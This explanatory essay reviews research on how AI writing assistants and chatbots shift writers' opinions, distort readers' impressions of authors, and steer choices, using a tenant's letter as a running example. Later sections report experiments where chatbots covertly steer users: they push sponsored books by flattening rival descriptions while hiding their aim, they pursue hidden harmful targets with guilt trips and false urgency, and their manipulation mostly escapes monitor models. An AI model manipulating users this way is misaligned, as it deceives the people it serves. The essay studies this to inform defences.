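People who wrote with the assistant shifted more than people who read its arguments as a list, so new information cannot be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci mentions three theories from psychology that could account for the rest. Applied to the tenant, they go like this:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** She has written that the cap would protect families. It would be uncomfortable to say afterwards that she doubts it, so she adjusts her opinion to match.
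- **Self-perception.** She was never sure what she thought. She looks at her letter and infers that she must be in favour.
- **Biased scanning.** She has spent half an hour on arguments for the cap, so those are the ones that come to mind when somebody asks for her opinion.

The experiments were not designed to test which of these theories is right, but the theories make different predictions. If biased scanning is the main cause, the tenant's opinion should drift back once she has thought about housing supply for a while. If she inferred her opinion from her own letter, she may keep it for as long as she remembers writing the letter.

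The list is also an imperfect comparison, because participants read it once, before they started, whereas each autocomplete suggestion arrived just as they were looking for something to say. Some of autocomplete's advantage may come from this timing rather than from putting words in the writer's own essay.

### Reacting to suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do as suggestions appear. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant based on GPT-3, then replayed each session to its writer, pausing at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking.

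People usually start writing by searching their memory. One participant recalled friends made during the pandemic, and another recalled how his wife had lost friends over politics. When they paused to think, the AI suggested a complete sentence after about two seconds. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. She had stopped asking herself what she thought about the subject and started asking whether she agreed with the suggestion, which is an easier question.

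Participants in a study by Bhat and colleagues accepted AI-suggested sentences that they broadly agreed with, or that merely didn't contradict their views. Several took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a run of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Many then added examples from their own lives, which made the assistant's point sound like theirs and gave them another reason to believe it. The researchers call this *reactive writing*.

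Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. One said, "I have deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it." But they couldn't choose which suggestions they saw, and an assistant that supplies only points against social media can change an essay's position considerably without offering a sentence its writer would reject. Even the two participants who disliked a suggestion enough to argue against it ended up writing about a topic the assistant had introduced.

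Three of the 19 people found the assistant a nuisance throughout, and one of them, a trained writer, typed as fast as he could to keep the suggestions from appearing.

The researchers analysed logs from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment to see whether the pattern held more widely. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time, presumably because they spent much of the rest reading suggestions. The topics they wrote about closely followed those the assistant suggested. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of what the critical assistant suggested and 14.5% of what people wrote with it.

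Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. If 20% of writers would have raised the topic anyway, about 50% would raise it after seeing a suggestion. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 20% to about 29%.

These figures partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone about to discuss addiction is more likely to get suggestions about it. The comparison between the two assistants is better evidence of the assistant's influence on the writer, because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. But the sessions come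 from the same experiment that first found the shift in opinions, so they help explain that result but don't independently confirm it.

### What strangers infer about the author

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether text written with AI assistance is faithful to its author. The study included 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK, plus further readers for two later experiments. They call it *distortion* when AI assistance systematically changes how readers see a writer or her opinions.

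In the main study, 1,501 people each gave their views on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the person's rating, bullet points or paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then choose between the two versions.

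Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and a typical edit left it about 96% the same. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%. They had already written their own paragraphs, so laziness doesn't explain the preference. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

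More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers excluded cases where writers had preferred their own version, so the results describe text that the writers were willing to endorse. Readers judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident when their paragraphs were AI-assisted. AI assistance also made writers seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. All three models had similar effects.

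The researchers had also asked writers how they would feel about changes of this kind. On their scale, 50 means ambivalent.

| How the paragraph or author seemed with AI help | Change in readers' ratings (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

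Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This comparison matters because a difference between the two versions could also mean that the AI had corrected a false impression. Someone with strong views might, for example, write a weak paragraph that makes her seem half-hearted.

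The distortion was largest when the model had little to work from. Averaged over 20 rating scales, it was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement score and 10.2 when it received bullet points. The distortion was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" the writer's whole paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it.

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, because a very low score is often partly bad luck and would rise on a second try. But the overall spread in apparent confidence also narrowed, which regression to the mean wouldn't explain.

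Two further experiments tested whether the distortions affect readers. In one, 802 readers received 20 pence each time they read a paragraph and could pass any of the money to its author. They were told the author would get three times that amount and could send some back, so passing on more meant trusting the author more. On average, authors received 1.56 pence more when their paragraphs were AI-assisted. In the other experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than human ones.

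The gains in trust and persuasion were concentrated in the paragraphs that the AI had distorted most. Where it had distorted little, the gain in trust was small and the researchers detected no gain in persuasion. They conclude that the effects come from distortion, not from AI assistance itself. But "distortion" in this analysis includes seeming clearer and better informed, and the AI changes weak writing the most. The highly distorted paragraphs may therefore be good ones that replaced poor ones.

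### Asking only for a grammar check

A cautious writer might do all the thinking herself and ask the assistant only to fix her mistakes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small commercial models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

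One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. After a "grammar" edit by Claude Haiku, the passage said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The edit turned the student's doubts about the cars into support for introducing them later. An author skimming for typos could easily miss the change because most of the words are still her own.

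To compare the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. The models' minimal edits also cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removes much of the "I" and "my" from an argument based on experience.

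The expert's comments complicate this test because some of them asked for changes of substance, which conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar when a model received both. But the comments can't be the main cause of the changes, because the researchers also ran the models without them and found that the comments, if anything, reduced the changes. Another limitation is that embeddings respond to both wording and meaning, so a large average movement doesn't show how many conclusions the models reversed.

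In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could choose to use an assistant. Those who had it write much of the essay were 68.9% more likely than the control group to produce an essay that took no side. They said the result was less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written alone. Because participants chose how much to use the assistant, the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

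AI made essays more neutral here but made authors look more extreme in the British study, which seems odd. The most likely reason is that the models were given different information. Röttger and colleagues gave them a position to defend, and a model given a side argues it fluently and drops the writer's hesitations. The essay writers could give the model only a question, and a model without a side tends to set out both. If so, the tenant's letter is at risk of exaggeration, because the assistant already had evidence that she favoured the cap.

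### Trying to reduce the distortion

Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers accept distorted text because they don't know that AI distorts it. Some of the 669 new writers had to acknowledge a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred.

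The researchers infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. They are right about ignorance of AI's general tendency to exaggerate, although with fewer than 200 people in each group they could have missed a modest effect. But a writer who knows about this tendency still doesn't know whether AI has exaggerated in the paragraph she is reading. She already knows what she meant, so it is hard for her to see what a stranger will take from the text.

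With another 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the AI's text instead. They added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and telling it not to distort the writer's position. The AI's paragraphs had made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With the added instructions, the effect was 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Reranking* worked better. The researchers trained one model to predict how readers would place a writer from her bullet points, had she written the paragraph herself, and another to predict how they would place her from an AI draft. The assistant then produced several drafts, and the software chose the one with the smallest penalty:

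penalty = weight × difference in extremity between the draft and her own text

Extremity is the distance from 50, the midpoint of the scale. The weight is 0.688 if the draft is more extreme than her own text and 0.448 if it is more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme. Suppose the tenant's own paragraph would have placed her at 70, an extremity of 20, and the assistant offers three drafts:

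- A draft that places her at 88 is 18 points too extreme, for a penalty of 12.4.
- A draft that places her at 74 is 4 points too extreme, for a penalty of 2.8.
- A draft that places her at 65 is 5 points too moderate, for a penalty of 2.2.

The software picks the draft at 65, even though the one at 74 is slightly closer to her.

Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The milder drafts also weakened two effects that writers liked, shrinking the gain in apparent confidence by 27.3% and the gain in clarity by 26.9%. Readers tend to see the same authors as extreme, confident and clear, so selecting against one of these impressions weakens the others.

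This gives developers little reason to adopt reranking, since training on users' approval would favour the version that exaggerates. Even so, writers preferred the more faithful paragraph to their own almost half the time.

### The tenant's letter

Both effects could affect how the council reads the tenant's letter. It will probably think the writer is surer, better informed and somewhat more committed to the cap than she is. It may also overestimate her education and income, and looking well-off is a disadvantage when she is writing because she can't afford her rent. In the British study, AI assistance multiplied the odds that readers placed a writer in a higher income band by 4.4, and in a higher education band by 5.3.

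The paragraph about children changing schools is misleading in another way. A councillor who reads it in a personal letter may well assume that the sender has children, though the letter never says so. The letter also leaves out the question she did have, whether the cap would reduce the supply of homes.

Her opinion has also shifted. She accepted the point about schools because she had no objection to it, and now argues it as her own. This is reactive writing, except that she reacted to a whole draft instead of one sentence at a time. She added almost nothing of her own, so she may have had less chance to talk herself into the argument, but keeping nearly every word could leave more room for distortion. The experiments don't show which effect is greater for her, because those that measured writers' opinions used autocomplete and the one that measured readers' impressions used whole paragraphs.

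She could have written her own letter first and then asked for improvements. Naaman works this way, and told Science News that he then at least knows "the seed" of an idea is his. This should protect her opinion better than her text. Röttger's writers all wrote their own paragraphs before seeing the AI's, and most still chose the AI's. Giving the model the full paragraph reduced the distortion by roughly half.

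### Can a paragraph she prefers misrepresent her?

One could argue that the tenant knows her own views better than any reader does. On this view, if she has read the paragraph, was free to change it and says it expresses her opinion better than her own attempt, a researcher with a rating scale is in no position to correct her. Most people have heard someone else say exactly what they had been struggling to put into words.

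That argument works for the content of each sentence. If she sincerely agrees that rent increases force children to change schools, the letter doesn't misrepresent her on that point. But the letter can give a false picture of her even if she agrees with every sentence, because the picture also depends on what the letter emphasizes, how confident it sounds and what it leaves out. She is the authority on her own opinions, but readers' judgments are better evidence of what strangers will infer from her prose, and readers judged writers less accurately when AI had helped.

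Her preference is also weaker evidence than it looks. She chose between two paragraphs, and the one she preferred can still be wrong. People like a paragraph for its clarity as well as its accuracy, and these are hard to judge separately when one version is much better written.

Some misrepresentation is deliberate and no worse than wearing a suit to an interview. A tenant who wants the council to take her seriously may be glad to sound more confident than she feels. The writers in Röttger's study mostly welcomed changes that made their writing seem better. But they objected to seeming more extreme and then approved paragraphs that made them seem so, which suggests that, at least for them, the exaggeration wasn't deliberate.

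A text that misrepresents its writer can also become accurate because the writer's views change. Suppose the tenant was at 65 on the cap when she signed a letter that made her sound like a 75, and having written it moves her to 75 over the following days. If a council officer then rang to ask whether the letter reflected her views, she would honestly say yes, though her agreement may not be enough to make the letter her own. Asking writers afterwards is therefore a poor way to detect distortion, because those whom the text has influenced most will find the least wrong with it.

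## Whether people notice that they are being steered

"If it were influencing me, I would notice." People often say this about advertising, and it is just as natural to say it about an AI assistant. If it were true, hidden influence would be much less worrying, because users could discount it. The thought depends on three assumptions:

- Influence leaves a trace that a person can feel, such as a sense of pressure.
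- People can tell what caused their own judgements.
- People look for influence in themselves as carefully as they look for it in others.

Psychologists tested versions of all three assumptions long before chatbots existed. The results counted against the assumptions, although later critics have narrowed the conclusions those results support.

### Influence without a feeling

People notice some kinds of influence. Janice could feel her father's guilt trip all weekend. But a person who changes her mind after reading a list of facts feels that she is thinking for herself, no matter who chose the facts.

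In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the other one. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers named this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

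The result may show inattention more than an inability to notice. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who first helped people recall, step by step, how they had chosen. Detection rose from 33% to 80%. People could often remember how they had chosen but didn't try to unless someone prompted them, and users don't normally have such an interview after a chat with an assistant.

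People are better at noticing changes to their political answers than changes to their choice of the prettier of two strangers, perhaps because they care more about politics, but they still miss many. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that people had just given to a political survey. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions then shifted towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the answer they took to be theirs. The tenant does something similar when she explains the point about schools to her neighbour.

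### Explaining one's own judgements

In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of many such cases.

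Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people give a plausible theory of why anyone would choose it. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to guess the same causes that participants reported. Such theories are often right. If a tenant says a savings figure convinced her, she is probably correct, but her neighbour could have guessed the same reason without access to her thoughts.

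Critics raised three main objections:

- Smith and Miller (1978) thought the test unfair. The researchers knew about the effect of position only because they had compared many shoppers, while each shopper saw one arrangement.
- Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to if they do so during the task. The errors come mostly from reconstructing it later.
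- Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers looked from left to right and favoured the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. In that case position was not what they were responding to, and they were right to deny it.

The second objection fits the writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues replayed, since some writers could say when a suggestion had interrupted their thinking.

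The first objection works as a defense of the shoppers, but it doesn't help someone who expects to notice an assistant's influence. The tenant can tell by introspection what she thinks now, but not what she would have thought if she had started with a different question, even if she remembers every step of her reasoning.

### Looking for bias in oneself

People who accept that influence often goes unnoticed tend to think it happens mainly to others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people rated themselves less susceptible than the average American to a range of biases. In one study, participants rated themselves on several qualities and then read about the tendency to rate oneself too highly. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

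Pronin's later work suggests an explanation. People judge others by their actions, but look inward for a biased motive when judging themselves. When they find none, they conclude that they were objective, although looking inward is a poor way to detect influence that leaves no feeling.

Some people really are less biased than average, so the study shows that some members of a group must be wrong about themselves, but not which ones. Reasoning ability doesn't seem to make people more accurate about themselves, since West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on tests of reasoning had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

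Communication researchers call the same pattern in the media the *third-person effect*. People expect a message to sway others more than themselves. Part of this gap may come from overestimating the effect on others. If a chatbot's hidden arguments hardly sway anyone, as in Kalla's eight-week experiment, then someone who believes they affect everyone else but not him is wrong mainly about everyone else. However, most people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete denied an influence on themselves that the researchers could measure.

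### An aim, a direction and a change

"Noticing influence" can mean noticing any of three things:

- **An aim.** Someone wants the user to end up with a particular belief or choice.
- **A direction.** The user can tell which belief or choice that is.
- **A change.** The user can tell that her own view or choice has moved, and roughly how far.

A person can notice any of these without the others. If the tenant talks to a chatbot that introduces itself as a campaigner for the cap, she knows the aim and the direction but may not realize how far it has moved her. Or she may know that she changed her mind that evening but not that a landlords' association paid for the arguments.

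To correct for an AI's influence, a user needs to recognise its aim, its direction and how far it has changed her. Similarly, knowing that bathroom scales are faulty is little help without knowing whether they read too high or too low, and by how much. Most experiments on AI influence examine whether people recognise the aim, fewer examine whether they recognise the direction, and people's sense of how far they have changed is the least studied.

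### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested the first two. In early 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and told them they would receive it. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have suited the shoppers as well as the others did.

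Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot that also listed the sponsored books first but kept the original descriptions. In the remaining conditions, the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books. One version did so openly, with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, while another had to avoid raising suspicion.

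After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they marked that were sponsored | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
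| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no detectable difference to what people chose. Instructing the model to persuade them did change their choices, and it worked about equally well with all five models in the study.

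The detection score combines the two columns before it. People who noticed no bias score zero, and the rest score the share of their marked books that really were sponsored. For the persuading chatbot:

22.3% × 80.1% ≈ 17.9%

(Other rows don't multiply out exactly because the researchers averaged over the five models.) The score is low because few people noticed that the chatbot was promoting certain books. Those who did notice were usually right about which ones.

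The 22.3% figure may be too high or too low as a measure of awareness. It may be too high because about 11% also reported bias with the neutral chatbot, and some people may say yes to any such question. It may be too low because people understand "bias" differently. In the condition with labels, the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot would promote certain products, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. It is unlikely that they all missed the warning, and some probably didn't consider a labeled advertisement to be bias. Similarly, a shopper without a warning could have noticed that the chatbot favored one book but taken this for an honest recommendation rather than an attempt to steer her.

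Even so, the chatbot must have swayed some people who reported nothing. Out of every 100 shoppers, about 34 more chose a sponsored book with the persuading chatbot than with the neutral one, but only about 22 noticed bias. Even if the chatbot swayed all 22, it must also have swayed at least 12 others. The true number is probably higher, because people who noticed were presumably harder to persuade.

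Shoppers rated their satisfaction, including whether they had felt in control, almost the same with the persuading chatbot (4.16 out of 5) as with the neutral one (4.19), as one would expect if they barely felt the influence.

### What hiding costs the persuader

The chatbots' tactics help to explain why so few people noticed. Almost every description of a sponsored book contained extravagant praise, which is easy to see. But the tactics most closely associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the *other* books and describing them flatly. A shopper who hasn't read a book can't tell that a flat description leaves out the best thing about it. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations, and the praise was too common for the researchers to measure its effect well.

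When the chatbot had to hide its purpose, it became more even-handed. Its descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than the others on average, and this gap shrank to 29 words. It also described the other books flatly much less often. These changes in tactics and wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the drop in how often people chose sponsored books, so much of what had made the chatbot persuasive had also made its purpose easier to notice.

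Compared with the neutral chatbot, open steering raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points and hidden steering raised them by 13.8. The detection score rose by 14.3 points with open steering and 5.9 with hidden steering. Both increases were about 60% smaller with hidden steering, so relative to the number of shoppers it influenced, it was about as detectable as open steering. A sponsor might still prefer hidden steering if a few complaints are enough to cause a scandal.

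Similar shares of people reported bias with the hidden version (14.6%) and with the neutral chatbot (10.7%), and the difference could be chance. But those who reported bias marked sponsored books 68% of the time, so some of them had noticed real bias.

### Knowing about the sponsor and choosing the book anyway

Labels told shoppers both the aim and the direction of the steering. With labels, the share of sponsored choices was 55.5%, down from 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Plausible effects range from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly didn't bring the share close to the 26.8% seen with the neutral chatbot.

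The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't use them to reassess the chatbot's advice. People may instead have taken the labels into account without knowing how much to discount the advice. A shopper who knows that the chatbot would have praised the book anyway still has to choose something, and the sponsored book has the longest and most appealing description. Some may also have reasoned that a sponsored book can be good, and the models occasionally encouraged this by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

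### Whether the shoppers regretted it

To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between conditions could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment, and made the offer again.

| Condition | Kept the book before | Kept the book after | Change (percentage points) |
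| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Chat that persuades | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Chat that persuades, with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Chat that persuades and hides it | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still kept it. A fall of five points is larger than it sounds, however, since most shoppers had already taken the dollar. With the persuading chatbot, about 152 people had kept their book and 26 of them now gave it up, or roughly one in six. With search, 10 of about 133 did, or one in 13. (A few people in each group switched the other way.)

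The offer is also a crude measure of regret. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so the two-thirds who preferred a dollar can't have wanted their book very much, whoever had recommended it. Nobody could swap their book for another one, so a shopper who would have liked the second book on the list better, but still preferred the sponsored one to a dollar, counts as satisfied.

Choosing the sponsored books at random also made regret less likely, because the promoted book was on average as good a match as any other. A real sponsor may be paying to sell something that people would otherwise not buy. The experiment therefore suggests only that people steered between similar cheap goods mostly don't mind enough to give them up. It provides little evidence about how people would react to being steered toward a loan or a medicine.

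The most puzzling result is that people who had seen labels, and so already knew about the sponsors, gave up their books as often as those who had not known. Perhaps the labels had never made clear to them what the chatbot was doing. Or perhaps being told that the study was about manipulation annoyed people enough that they rejected the book on principle.

### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with higher, though hypothetical, stakes. The 233 participants considered situations such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. The bad trackers included one that probably didn't exist and one whose subscription put it over budget. Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for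 at least ten turns, and rated them again.

Each participant used one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help. The second had a hidden target among the harmful options and earned points for steering the participant to it. The third had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

In the financial situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the hidden target and 59.6% with the target plus tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two.) In the emotional situations, the corresponding figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. A simple instruction was enough to increase harmful switches, and adding tactics didn't increase them further.

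The tactics may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but some participants mentioned them when commenting on the financial advice. None did with the helpful assistant, compared with 13.2% with the hidden target and 28.9% with the tactics. These percentages match 5 and 11 people out of 38, so the difference between the two manipulative versions could easily be due to chance. But it is consistent with the bookshop result, in which more people caught the more conspicuous chatbot. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% mentioned a motive with any version.

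At least three-quarters of participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, and Sabour and colleagues also infer from this that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This inference is weak because a customer can find a salesman on commission helpful while knowing that he wants the sale. The low number of comments is better evidence, but it also understates awareness, since people don't write down everything they suspect. Participants who had no money at risk also had less reason to be suspicious than someone buying a real tracker.

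### Can another model notice on the user's behalf?

If users miss hidden aims, a second model that reads the conversation might catch them. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested what such a model can infer in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as how to deal with loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it or put more money into risky investments. In others its hidden aim was benign, or it had none. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

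Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. Across all conditions, people's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, up or down.

The researchers first scored the conversations with tests that other teams had built to detect manipulation, deception or persuasion. The scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The strongest correlation was only 0.14, for a simple rating of how persuasive the assistant was overall. Flagging a guilt trip is worthwhile even if the guilt trip fails, but the user can't learn from the flag whether the tactic worked on her.

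Shen and colleagues then asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the models were picking up something. A comparison with a very lazy forecaster shows how little it was. Someone who always predicted "no change" would be wrong by 15.7 points on average, since that is how far people moved. The models' average errors were:

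| Forecaster | Average error (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.6 |
| Always predicting no change | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.6 |

Only GPT-4o did noticeably better than the lazy forecaster. Telling the models about the person's age, personality and values hardly helped. GPT-4o did best on conversations in which the assistant used personal details to pursue a harmful aim (a correlation of 0.54), perhaps because the steering was more obvious. All four models did worst when the assistant used such details for a benign aim.

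Newer models may predict better than these older ones. But the task itself is part of the difficulty, because the same reply can persuade one reader and irritate another even when both type the same thing. A transcript can show what a reply aims to do and in which direction it pushes, but much of the change in the reader doesn't appear in it.

### Remembering what one used to think

The user has a memory of what she thought before, which an outside model lacks, but memories of old opinions tend to shift toward the new ones. Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their views on bussing pupils to integrate schools. Some days later, the students discussed the issue in small groups, each of which included a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Many changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall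 their original answers, and said they would check, the students remembered having held views close to their new ones.

That experiment is old and tested only teenagers on one heated topic, and people don't always misremember their earlier views. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed remembered starting out neutral. But people who do misremember won't notice that their view has changed. The tenant who believes she favoured the cap all along could find out who paid for the assistant and which side it took, and still sincerely conclude that it made no difference to her.

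## What helps people resist

People who can't feel an influence may still resist it if somebody points it out. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with persuasion. For example, a shopper who recognises a sales pitch stops taking "that one really suits you" as an honest opinion. If this is right, a warning should help mainly when it tells people something new about the persuader.

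*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled decades of experiments in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive a message against their own view. In 17 studies, people warned before the message were less persuaded by it than unwarned people, by 0.38 standard deviations. Warnings probably didn't remove the message's effect. In seven other comparisons, warned people who received the message still ended up slightly closer to its position than people who had received no message, though these results varied a lot.

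Before the message arrived, however, warned people shifted their views towards its position by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting their self-image, since people can't be talked into something they already believe. This shift disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message.

Warnings also produced more resistance when people had something at stake in the topic, in five of the six studies that varied this and measured opinions after the message. These people seem to resist by thinking of arguments for the view they already hold, or because they dislike being pushed, and either response can protect a mistaken view as easily as a correct one.

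### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a plausible range from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more. Most people believed the label they saw, but the AI label described the model as an expert, which may have reassured some readers.

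Some earlier studies seem to conflict with this finding. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or their source less competent, when a label said that an AI had written them. Participants in those experiments rated the message or its source, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds about the policy, which can happen even when people think less of the source.

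*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a test of whether an AI disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive on them. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the campaign's position, while those who saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out an effect of the disclosure larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

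Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. But the label gave them almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required this kind of *identity disclosure*. Article 50 of the AI Act obliges providers of chatbots, and of other systems that deal directly with people, to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. Identity disclosure seems to do very little to protect people from persuasion by an obvious chatbot, but the rule may be useful for other reasons. People may want to know whether the voice on the phone is human, and the experiment did not test social media posts, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote them.

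### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue a particular side, to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was doing so. This *intent disclosure* cut the attitude shift to 6.3 points. People who saw it reported arguing back more and rated the conversation more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

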